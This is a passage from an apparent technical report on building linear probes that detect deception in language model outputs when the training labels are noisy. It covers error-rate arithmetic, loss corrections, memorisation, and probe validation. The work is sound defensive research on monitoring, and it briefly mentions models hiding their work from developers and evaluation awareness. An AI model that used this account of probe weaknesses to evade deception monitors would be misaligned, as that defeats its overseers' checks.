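| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 640,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 360,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times | 160,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 40,000 |
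| 45% | 10% | 100 times | 10,000 |

The number of labels needed rises modestly until about 20% of them are wrong, then climbs steeply. Improving a labeller's accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the number needed by three-quarters, while going from 90% to 100% cuts it by a little over a third.

Suppose each activation has 4,000 entries that vary independently with the same spread, and the true averages for deceptive and honest answers are twice that spread apart. With 100,000 correctly labelled answers, half of them deceptive, the estimated direction is typically about 11 degrees from the true one. The angle is about 18 degrees with 20% of the labels flipped, and 45 degrees with 40% flipped. With only 1,000 answers, all correctly labelled, it is about 63 degrees, which is worse than with 100,000 answers and 40% of the labels flipped. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so 1,000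 labels would do better in practice, but the errors would do the same relative damage.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, found the same dependence in a different problem. They wanted to choose the correct rule from a finite list using examples whose labels are flipped at random with probability ρ, and they chose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share ρ of the labels because of the flips. A rule that is wrong about a share ε of the examples disagrees with a share ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). If 20% of the labels are wrong, a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 23% of them and the correct rule with 20%. If 40% are wrong, the figures are 41% and 40%. The number of examples needed to tell the two rules apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their disagreement rates, which again gives the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

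Errors chosen by an adversary do far more damage than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of rule types, no method can reliably reach a 5% error rate if an adversary controls 5% of the examples and their labels. Careless annotators aren't adversaries, but the comparison shows how much the tolerance for random errors depends on their being random.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides an experimental check, although on handwritten digits rather than abstract concepts. Its image classifiers were trained on correct labels diluted with random ones. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The square rule predicts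 a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5, which is close given that the rule comes from comparing averages rather than training whole networks.

Rolnick and colleagues explain this result by arguing that random labels push the network's parameters in directions that roughly cancel when training averages over many examples, so the average gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. They found that the network was more robust to noise when each update averaged over a larger batch of examples, and that lower learning rates worked better as the noise increased.

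### When the concept is rare

Deception is probably much less common in ordinary text than in the developer's table. Suppose 1% of a million answers are deceptive, and the labeller has a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate. It marks 9,000 of the 10,000 deceptive answers as deceptive, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. Its precision is 9,000/58,500, or about 15%.

So α is 0.846 and β is 0.001 (1,000 missed cases among 941,500 answers). The difference between the averages keeps only 15.3% of its length, which by itself would mean the developer needs about 43 times as much text (1/0.153²). The developer needs less than that because the noisy "deceptive" group is larger. With correct labels, the group would have only 10,000 answers, and its average would contribute most of the sampling error. The noisy group has 58,500 answers, so its average is more stable, even though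 most of those answers are honest.

For two groups of n₁ and n₀ answers, the sampling variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. This variance is 5.6 times smaller for the noisy groups, so noisy labels require 43/5.6, or about 7.7, times as much text. A million noisy labels therefore estimate the direction about as well as 130,000 correct ones. If the developer needs just the direction, careful labelling is better value only if it costs less than 7.7 times as much per answer, including the cost of obtaining the text. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2 for the original table, in which a fifth of the answers are deceptive.

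In terms of the original error rates, with π the share of deceptive answers and q the share labelled "deceptive", the factor is

q(1 − q) / [π(1 − π)·(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)²].

The developer can use this to decide which errors to reduce first. At a prevalence of 1%, some possible labellers compare as follows.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Text needed, relative to correct labels |
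|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 100% | 5% | 17% | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.5% | 27% | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 1% | 34% | 6.2 times |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 2.4 times |

Halving the false alarms helps more than finding every deceptive answer. A labeller that misses half of the deceptive answers but has a false-positive rate of 1% is better than the original one. This holds for estimating a direction, because a missed case has little effect among nearly a million honest answers, but it does not hold for removing a concept.

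These figures assume that activations are equally spread out in both classes. If deceptive answers were spread twice as widely as honest ones in every direction, the factor would fall from 7.7 to about 2.8, because even correct labels would give an unstable average for the deceptive group. If they were spread half as widely, the factor would rise to about 27. The developer can estimate both spreads from the trusted set. Mixing the classes also adds some spread, but only along the line between the two averages, so it affects the measured length of that line but not its direction.

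The low precision also makes good probes score poorly. On these labels, a probe with a true AUC of 0.9 would score about 0.56, and a perfect one about 0.58. A developer who looked only at these scores could easily conclude that the network has no representation of deception.

### Correcting the loss

A ranking or a direction doesn't need any correction for random errors, but a yes-or-no decision usually does. Suppose the developer wants to flag every answer that is more likely deceptive than not. At the developer's error rates, an answer whose true probability of being deceptive, η(x), is 0.5 gets the label "deceptive" with probability 0.4375. A probe trained on the noisy labels should therefore use 0.4375 as its cut-off. In general, the cut-off is (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2. If the developer leaves it at 0.5, the probe flags only answers whose true probability of being deceptive is above 59%. Priebe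 and colleagues cite a 1992 bound by Lugosi on how much ignoring unequal error rates can raise a probe's own error rate. With the developer's labels, the probe's eventual error rate could be up to 42% higher than the lowest achievable one, for example 7.1% instead of 5%.

Instead of moving the cut-off, the developer can change the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let L₁ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the answer were deceptive, and L₀ the loss if it were honest. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with

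labelled "deceptive": [(1 − ρ₀)·L₁ − ρ₁·L₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

labelled "not deceptive": [(1 − ρ₁)·L₀ − ρ₀·L₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀).

They chose the weights so that, averaged over the possible labels, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true label would have given.

Suppose a probe gives a deceptive answer a 90% probability of being deceptive. With the standard logarithmic loss, L₁ is 0.11 and L₀ is 2.30. The corrected loss is −0.50 if the label is right and 2.53 if it is wrong. The label is right 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.50) + 0.2 × 2.53 ≈ 0.11, the same as L₁. Without the correction, the average would be 0.54, and training would push the probe to be less confident about an answer it had judged correctly.

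The correction removes this bias but can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Individual losses now range from −0.50 to 2.53 instead of from 0.11 to 2.30, so their average needs more examples to become stable. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the term for the model's complexity grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀). That term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant as noise increases takes a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)². The bound also requires a loss with a limited range. The logarithmic loss has no such limit, so a flexible network could drive the corrected loss on a single example towards minus infinity by memorising its label.

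They also analyse a simpler method, which weights the two kinds of mistake differently. At the developer's rates, failing to flag an answer labelled "deceptive" would have a weight of 0.5625, and flagging one labelled "not deceptive" would have a weight of 0.4375. All the losses stay positive, and most training software already supports such weights.

The audit described earlier sampled the two labelled groups separately, so it measured α and β directly. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) gives a corrected loss that uses α and β, so the developer doesn't need to convert them to ρ₁ and ρ₀. The loss is designed to reduce the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in the two classes. Menon and colleagues show that a developer who only wants to minimise this error doesn't need to know the label error rates.

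### Correcting with the wrong rates

The developer has only estimates of the error rates. The cut-off depends on the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates, so overestimating both by the same amount doesn't change it. Allowing for sampling error, the audit put the true-positive rate between 74% and 86%. If the developer used 74% instead of the true 80%, with the right false-positive rate, the probe would flag answers above a true probability of 46% instead of 50%. Using 86% would raise that cut-off to 54%.

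The effect on the corrected loss also follows from the algebra. If the developer uses an estimate r₁ for ρ₁ and r₀ for ρ₀, training behaves as if deceptive answers still had a flip rate of

(ρ₁ − r₁) / (1 − r₁ − r₀).

If r₁ is set to 14% when the true value is 20%, and ρ₀ has the right value, the remaining flip rate is about 8%, so an imperfect correction is still much better than none. If r₁ is set to 26%, the remaining rate is about −9%. A negative rate means the correction has gone too far. On an answer that is certainly deceptive, the logarithmic loss would then reward greater confidence without limit. The lower of two equally plausible estimates is therefore safer.

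Natarajan and colleagues artificially flipped labels in six small datasets, then trained classifiers using flip rates that were wrong by 10 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy mostly stayed close to what the true rates gave, though it declined as the rates became more wrong. Menon and colleagues estimated the rates from the noisy data alone. On a collection of spam emails, their classifier had an error rate of 6.5% without any flips. With 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels flipped, the error rate was 10.3% using the true rates and 10.8% using the estimated rates, so most of the increase came from the flips rather than from estimating the rates.

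These results are less reassuring for rare concepts, because at least 29% of the examples in each of Natarajan and colleagues' six datasets were positive. In the example with 1% prevalence, the labeller marks 5.85% of all answers as deceptive, and most of those are false positives. To recover the true share, the developer subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀, which gives 0.85%/0.85 = 1%. If the developer believed the false-positive rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.2%, more than twice the true share. If the developer believed it was 6%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

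## What a network's representations retain when it is trained on wrong labels

The calculations for random errors assume that training averages over the wrong labels. Taking the difference between two group averages does this, but a large network has enough parameters to fit wrong labels one by one. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that standard image networks can fit training sets whose labels are completely random. A network trained on the developer's million answers could in principle reproduce all 100,000 wrong labels, so high accuracy on the training labels is no evidence that it has learned the concept of deception.

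A linear probe can memorise too if it is trained on few examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with 4,000 inputs can usually fit random labels on up to about 8,000 examples. A million answers are far beyond that limit, but a probe fitted to a few thousand noisy labels can reproduce every error in them unless the developer penalises large weights or stops training early.

### Learning first and memorising later

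When some labels are wrong, networks tend to fit mostly the correct ones early in training and memorise the wrong ones later, as described in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose 100 deceptive answers have similar content, and 80 of them have the right label. In logistic training, each example moves the predicted probability towards its label, in proportion to the gap between the two. While the network gives all 100 answers a 50% probability of being deceptive, the 80 correct labels pull upwards by 0.5 each and the 20 wrong ones pull downwards by 0.5 each, so the prediction rises. At 80%, the correct labels pull by 0.2 each and the wrong ones by 0.8 each, so they balance. From then on, the network can reduce its loss only by memorising which 20 answers have the wrong label, using incidental details such as an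 unusual name.

A developer can respond by stopping training before the later phase, using held-back noisy labels to decide when. Memorising the training labels doesn't help the network predict random errors in the held-back labels, so its score on them falls once memorisation starts to do damage. Learning patterned errors doesn't lower the score in this way, because the same pattern appears in the held-back labels.

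Early stopping can also prevent a network from learning rare and subtle cases, because networks usually learn common, clear-cut ones first. For example, the network may recognise blatant lies but not misleading omissions. Feldman and Zhang argued in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that networks benefit from memorising atypical examples.

### Selecting examples by their loss

Small-loss selection uses the early phase of training to find wrong labels. The developer trains the network briefly, calculates the loss on every example, and continues training only on the low-loss examples. DivideMix, a widely used variant from 2020, keeps the high-loss examples but treats them as unlabelled.

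A correct label can also have a high loss. Suppose that after brief training the network gives a blatant lie a 95% probability of being deceptive. If the lie is wrongly labeled "not deceptive", the logarithmic loss is 3.0. If the network gives a subtle lie only a 10% probability of being deceptive, the correct label, "deceptive", has a loss of 2.3. A rule that drops every example with a loss above 2 removes both. Even if the original errors were random, the rule removes examples based on their content, so the remaining "deceptive" examples will contain too few subtle lies.

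In *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how well loss distinguishes mislabelled images from the 20% of correctly labelled images with the highest loss after a short period of ordinary training. Loss separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.503, almost no better than chance.

They propose looking at how each label would change the network. For the final layer, the size of that change depends on the prediction error and on the size of the activations. It separated the same two groups with an AUC of 0.823, but a hard, correctly labelled example can also cause a large change. Peng and colleagues therefore add a measure of direction, which they call relative geometric conflict. A second copy of the network, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's, supplies its own prediction for each example.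 The conflict is

1 − cos(change caused by the given label, change caused by the copy's prediction),

which is 0 if the two changes point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. The overall score gives 80% of the weight to conflict and 20% to relative size. An example with a bad score stays in the training set, but the network learns more from the copy's prediction and less from the label.

Peng and colleagues randomly made 20% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their method wrongly treated 16% of the hard but correctly labelled images as mislabelled, compared with 25% for the best of four earlier methods. Accuracy on new images was 93.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best earlier method. They used a short training schedule for every method, which probably disadvantaged some of them. DivideMix reached 79.5% in their test, but other researchers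 report about 96% at a similar noise level with full training.

The method also depends on the averaged copy being right more often than the labels. When trained on only a fifth of the images, the method wrongly treated 49% of the correctly labeled hard images as suspect, slightly more than the 46% for size alone. If annotators mark all role-play as deceptive, the copy will learn to do the same, and its predictions will not conflict with the wrong labels.

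The measure is also cruder for deception, which has only two classes, than in the tests by Peng and colleagues, which all had at least ten. With two classes, a label can only raise or lower the probability of "deceptive", so the conflict for any one prediction is either 0 or 2. Suppose an answer is labelled "deceptive" and the network gives that class a probability of 30%. If the copy gives 45%, the label and the copy would both raise the network's probability, so the conflict is 0. If the copy gives 20%, they would move it in opposite directions, so the conflict is 2. Averaging over several rounds of training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

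### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Networks can do well without any of these remedies if they have enough correct labels. In the dilution experiment described earlier, Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed and added random ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. About 11% of all the labels were then right, compared with 10% expected by chance. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, still reached 91% accuracy on new digits. A perceptron, which has only one layer, reached about 40%.

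Networks tolerated fewer random labels per correct label on harder tasks. A 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with 10 random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an 18-layer network trained with 5 random labels for each correct one included the right class in its top five predictions 70% of the time.

Learning from heavily diluted labels takes a very large dataset. If the number of correct labels needed for 90% accuracy on MNIST keeps growing as it did between dilutions of 10 and 50, a dilution of 100 needs roughly 20,000 correct labels and two million labels in total. Accuracy drops sharply with fewer labels than required and improves little with more. For a yes-or-no concept, random labels are right half the time, so a dilution of 100 means that 49.5% of the labels are wrong. The developer would then need about 10,000 times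 as many labels as if all were correct, according to the sample-size formula.

Most of the random labels in these experiments belonged to repeated images, so the same picture of a 7 appeared once as a 7 and many more times with random labels. No network can fit contradictory labels for one image, so this design may have limited memorisation. Rolnick and colleagues got nearly identical results when the randomly labelled images were all different. However, that version started from 2,500 correct labels, and MNIST has enough other images for only about 23 random labels per correct one. It therefore doesn't show whether a network would avoid memorising the random labels if there were 100 for each correct one.

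The harm also depended on which images had the wrong labels. When the randomly labelled images came from a different photograph collection, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only half as much, and images of pure static did no noticeable harm. Random labels on texts unrelated to deception may therefore do less damage than the same number of errors on texts that involve it. Rolnick and colleagues also let the wrong labels favour particular classes, at a dilution of 20, which made little difference until the favoured wrong class was almost as common as the right one. In every version, the chance of an error depended at most on the true class, not on the image, so these results are evidence only about random errors.

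### Wrong answers from a good representation

Accuracy measures a network's outputs, but a developer who wants to find or edit a concept cares more about the layers before the final one. Those layers may have learned the right distinctions even if the final layer attaches the wrong labels to them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* by training networks on noisy labels, freezing them, and fitting a new linear layer to a small set of correct labels. The developer's equivalent would be to train on the full dataset and then fit a probe to the trusted set.

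In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes, they moved 80% of the labels to the next class on the list, so that the most common label for each class was wrong. A network trained on these labels with DivideMix had an accuracy of 0.2%, because it had learned to tell the classes apart but had learned the wrong names for them. With a new final layer fitted to 50 correct labels per class, the same network reached 76.1%, nearly as good as the 77.1% of a network trained entirely on correct labels. With ten correct labels per class, it reached 73.8%.

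In the CIFAR-10 experiment, labels were swapped between similar classes, such as deer and horse, again at a noise level of 80%. The new layer raised accuracy from 56.2% to 88.7% with a hundred correct labels in total, and to 93.9% with 5,000.

Less could be recovered when the wrong labels were completely random. Li and colleagues replaced 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and the network trained on them reached 75.4% accuracy. Fitting a new layer to 5,000 correct labels raised this only to 80.4%, compared with 95% for a network trained on correct labels. The representation itself was worse, so relabelling the network's outputs couldn't fix it.

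These figures all come from networks trained with DivideMix, which reduces memorisation. Li and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way until they had fitted nearly all the noisy labels. The convolutional networks' representations were still useful, and at most noise levels they were better than those of fully connected networks, which have no built-in bias towards local patterns in an image. So memorising wrong labels doesn't necessarily destroy what a network has learned.

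A poor result from a new layer is harder to interpret, because the layer can use only information that a linear classifier can read and has few examples to learn from. With DivideMix, the fully connected network scored about 38% on CIFAR-10 after refitting, whether 20% or 90% of the labels were random. With 20% random labels, the same network scored 52% using ordinary training and its own final layer.

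### When the errors need different features

Li and colleagues explain their results by comparing how many examples a network needs to learn the concept with how many it needs to learn the errors. They also prove a theorem for a simplified form of training, in which each part of the network learns its own step in turn. If the correct and wrong labels can both be computed from the same features, and the correct labels are a linear function of those features, a network suited to the task still learns the features from noisy labels. Errors that depend only on the true class fit this condition, because a network must recognise a deer to predict that it will probably be labelled "horse".

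A network can lose a concept when the wrong labels depend on other content in the input. Li and colleagues coloured one pixel pink in every CIFAR-10 image and used that pixel's position as the correct label. The wrong labels gave the object in the photograph. A fully connected network learns the pixel's position from far fewer examples than a convolutional network does, but a convolutional network is better at recognising objects. With half of the labels replaced, both types represented the position almost perfectly. With three-quarters replaced, the fully connected network still scored 100% after refitting, but the convolutional network had learned to follow the errors and scored only 15%, when guessing gives 10%.

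Deception labels could cause a similar problem. A language model can probably recognise role-play from surface cues more easily than it can recognise an intention to mislead. If too many of the "deceptive" labels mark role-play instead, the trusted set may not be enough to recover deception from the trained layers. The experiment doesn't give a threshold for this, because the collapse somewhere between 50% and 75% occurred on one artificial task with one training method.

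### What was there without the labels

A good score after refitting doesn't prove that the network learned the concept from the noisy labels. In the pink-pixel experiment, the fully connected network scored 99.7% on the pixel's position after refitting, even though the labels it was first trained on named only the object. The position is easy to read from the image, and training had not erased that information.

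A fair test therefore compares the trained network with an untrained one. Li and colleagues did this for a network that takes a graph, a set of points joined by links, and reports the largest number of links at any point. They added a random amount, 10 on average, to every label. The network learned to overestimate, so its outputs were far off. When a new layer was fitted to correct labels, the average error fell below 5%, compared with about 13% for a new layer on an untrained network. Training on labels that were all wrong had improved the representation because the labels still tended to be higher when the correct answer was higher.

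Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained with Random Labels?* (2020) that networks trained on random labels could then learn a new task faster. Such networks can pick up regularities in the inputs, but the labels carry no information about which regularities make up a concept.

For a language model, the natural baseline is the same model before training on the noisy labels. If a probe fitted to the trusted set ranks deceptive answers equally well before and after that training, the noisy labels have added little that the probe can detect.

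### Wrong labels in pretraining

All these tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, also tested networks on different kinds of data. They trained image networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels randomly wrong, and other networks on 15 million captioned photographs with the same shares of captions swapped. They then froze each network and fitted a linear layer to a new task, using that task's own labels.

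In 14 of these tasks, the test images came from the same source as the images used to fit the layer. Average accuracy on these tasks rose slightly with 5% or 10% noise in pretraining and fell with more. In the other tests, the type of image changed between fitting and testing, for example from photographs to sketches. Accuracy on these tests fell with any noise in pretraining, and fell further as the noise increased.

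To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues measured how the activations spread out over different directions. Noise spread them more evenly over more directions, so the strongest direction accounted for a smaller share. The researchers suggest that a few extra directions add information useful for new tasks, but that further ones mostly encode the noise. They link the weaker main direction to poorer performance on changed data. This evidence is correlational, but they also trained a small additional network to reshape the activations in the opposite way to noise. With this network added, the networks pretrained on correct labels did best on the 14 ordinary tasks, and the gap on changed data narrowed.

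In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's. On ImageNet itself, 30% label noise reduced the transformer's accuracy from 78.7% to 68.1%, while an older convolutional network fell only from 80.0% to 73.1%. They also let later training change the pretrained parameters instead of freezing them, and the difference between clean and noisy pretraining shrank as more parameters were allowed to change. After full retraining on the new task, the difference nearly disappeared in the convolutional network but remained substantial in the transformer.

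The benefit of slight noise is too small to justify adding errors on purpose. In object detection, for example, average precision rose from 38.5 to 38.6. The worse performance on changed data matters more to a developer who wants to detect deception. A probe tested on held-out answers from the same prompts could look as good or slightly better, while doing worse on kinds of deception that the dataset doesn't contain.

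There is much less evidence from language models. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues applied their additional network to several, including BERT, GPT-2 and an OpenAI model available only through an interface, and it improved the average score on changed data for all of them. The OpenAI model's score rose from 44.1 to 53.5, but an additional network without the correction for noise reached 51.3, so most of the gain came from the extra layers. These models also learned mainly by predicting text rather than human labels, and Chen and colleagues had no versions trained on cleaner text for comparison. A developer can't infer from these results how many wrong deception labels a language model can tolerate. Peng and colleagues' 2026 method has also been tested only on images so far.

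### Pretraining as protection

Pretraining can also protect a network from wrong labels in later training. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) studied this with simulated annotators in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They trained a varied group of models on part of a dataset with correct labels and had those models label the rest. Like people, the models made more mistakes on difficult images. On CIFAR-10, their errors were modestly closer to those of human annotators than random label flips were.

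Gu and colleagues then trained networks on the simulated labels, starting either from random parameters or from parameters pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a cats-versus-dogs task, the pretrained networks were more accurate and generally lost less accuracy as label errors increased. Pretraining didn't help on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue. They attribute this to the tissue images looking nothing like ImageNet photographs, which made the pretrained features of little use.

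This suggests that wrong labels do less damage when the network already has the features a concept needs. Training then only has to select and combine them, whereas a concept that was rare in pretraining requires new features, which the network must learn from the noisy labels. Language models' pretraining data includes a great deal of text about lies, fraud and betrayal, so learning to recognise ordinary deception is probably more like classifying cats and dogs than classifying lymph nodes. The data has less about models that conceal the results of their own work from their developers. Coverage of harmfulness may also vary, with more text about threats than about specialised chemical hazards. But the comparison rests on one medical dataset, which was also a harder task, with 88% accuracy on correct labels against 98% for cats and dogs.

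Two other results from Gu and colleagues give more reason to worry about wrong labels for deception. Wrong labels did more damage when one class was much rarer than the other, even with the same total number of examples. In both yes-or-no tasks, most training methods also did worse with the simulated annotators' errors than with the same number of randomly flipped labels. Gu and colleagues attribute this to errors concentrating on ambiguous examples near the boundary between the classes, where correct labels matter most. On CIFAR-100, the simulated annotators' errors did less damage than random ones, because the annotators mostly confused similar classes, such as one mammal with another. Labelling answers as deceptive or not is a yes-or-no task, so estimates based on random errors are likely to be too optimistic.

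## Finding an existing concept with noisy labels

If a pretrained language model already represents deception, the developer's labels only have to distinguish that concept from everything else it represents, and fairly inaccurate labels can do that.

Suppose the model has 16,000 candidate directions. One of them sorts answers into deceptive and honest with 95% accuracy, and none of the others exceeds 85%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,900 correctly labelled answers are enough to identify the best direction with 99% confidence. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, about 8,000 answers are enough. With a million candidates, that number rises only to about 10,000, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

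Real networks don't provide a list of candidate concepts, and labels can't select a concept that the model lacks. If the concept is missing, the labels would select whatever in the model matches them best, such as a direction for sales talk.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, argue that fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a new task, also often works by selecting from what the model already knows. After fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred questions with answers, their models answered new questions on unrelated subjects better than chance. So few examples could hardly have taught the models those answers. The models had probably learned them in pretraining, and fine-tuning got them to use that knowledge.

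### Fitting and checking a probe

In full, the recipe for a probe is:

1. Save the last token's activations for every labelled answer, at several layers rather than one.
2. Rescale each entry to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026).
3. Fit a logistic regression at each layer, with a penalty on large weights. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten strengths of penalty, the largest ten billion times the smallest.
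4. Keep the layer and penalty that give the highest AUC on held-back answers.
5. Measure the AUC again on the trusted set.

The difference of averages can replace the regression in step 3 and has no penalty to tune. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used it to look for a direction that separates tests from real use. The researchers built a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets, 480 in total, and kept the best layer for each dataset.

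With so many candidates, some will score well by luck. The developer can measure how well by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for the correctness of medical answers this way. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the best layer reached 0.622 in one case, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for real labels. A developer who picks the best layer should compare its score with the best shuffled score, not with 0.5.

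The held-back answers should also come from different questions than the training answers. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising a question it has seen. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of models trained to give wrong answers, separating the questions lowered the AUC by only 0.019 at most. The effect could be larger elsewhere, though, and the check takes little effort.

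A model may have the concept even if the probe scores low. A linear probe can find only what a single direction separates, and a probe on the last token may miss information at earlier tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, which raised the AUC on a hate-speech dataset from 0.72 to 0.81. Deception can depend on one sentence in the middle of a long answer, so the developer should probably try both the last-token probe and the one that weights tokens.

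### Random flips on 113 datasets

To test probes under label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects ranging from grammar to hate speech. They trained on up to 1,024 examples per dataset. They flipped a random share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0 to 50%, and left the test labels unchanged.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly asked whether a sparse autoencoder would help. This second network rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. If each feature corresponds to one concept, as researchers hope, the autoencoder would supply the list of candidates that real networks lack. For each dataset, they took the 128 features whose averages differed most between the labelled classes, fitted a logistic regression to them, and compared this probe with a logistic regression on the original activations.

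The autoencoder gave no meaningful advantage on average at any noise level. It helped on some datasets, but a developer couldn't have known in advance which ones. The result was the same with a second language model. One reason may be that the features are narrower than the concepts people want. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

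This experiment compared two kinds of probe and wasn't designed to find how much noise a probe tolerates. The sample-size formula for random errors gives a rough estimate. If the classes are evenly divided, 1,024 labels with 20% flipped are about as useful as 370 correct ones. That falls to about 160 with 30% flipped and 40 with 40% flipped. By this estimate, 30% noise is acceptable if a probe can learn the concept from 160 correct examples. Small amounts of noise seem to matter little in practice. When *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) flipped 5% to 15% of the labels for probes used to evaluate autoencoder features, the correlation between probes and features fell only slightly.

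In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues chose among five probing methods by AUC on held-out data. They did not do this for the noisy datasets, because the held-out labels were unreliable too. They suggest that a developer in that position would use whichever method had worked best in other settings.

If the label errors are random, this advice depends on the size of the dataset. Holding back a fifth of 1,024 examples gives about 205 for comparing probes. Suppose two probes have true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87, and 30% of the labels are flipped. Their expected AUCs on the noisy labels are 0.66 and 0.648, but the sampling error on each is about 0.04, so choosing between them would be close to guessing. With 200,000 held-back answers, the developer could easily tell them apart, provided the errors were random.

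CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, already had many errors before anyone flipped a label. It is a collection of English sentences that linguists labelled as acceptable or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority verdicts.

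Overall, the probes were about as accurate as the labels they were trained on. On the sentences where the majority verdict contradicted the label, a classifier using a single autoencoder feature did best, followed by the 128-feature probe and then the ordinary one. This fits the idea of selection, since a classifier with fewer choices is less able to learn the labels' mistakes. But the 25% figure is probably too high, because native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels. The models also classified as ungrammatical the sentence "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct.

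### A few positives and many negatives

A developer may have only a few confirmed cases of deception but thousands of ordinary answers. Training on equal numbers of each would discard most of the ordinary answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether keeping the extra negative examples helps, using email spam and the honesty labels from MASK. They trained with either as many negative examples as positive ones or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

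The next table gives the gain from using all the negatives, averaged over the five best probes. The last column is the change in the true-positive rate, in percentage points, at a cut-off that flags 1% of the negatives.

| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
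| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Text-message spam, after training on email | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Text-message spam, after training on email | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce, and they didn't clearly help on a different kind of message. A difference of averages improves because both averages are unstable with five examples in each class, and adding 1,745 negatives makes the negative average almost exact. This roughly halves the variance of the difference. The remaining half comes from the five positives, so more negatives can't reduce it.

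Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails modelled on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised the AUC by 0.026 and the true-positive rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling worked best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally declined, especially when there were very few real examples. Many of the generated emails resembled one another, so the probes may have learned the generator's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't try synthetic positives on MASK, and a model asked to invent new forms of deception might produce even less varied examples than GPT-4o-mini did for spam.

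The researchers trusted the positives they used in these experiments. If one of five "deceptive" answers is really honest, it makes up a fifth of the positive average, and there are too few other mislabeled answers for its quirks to average out. A developer with so few positives should check every one. The negatives need much less checking, because if 1% of 1,750 unchecked answers are deceptive, the difference between the averages shrinks by only 1%.

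### Fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels

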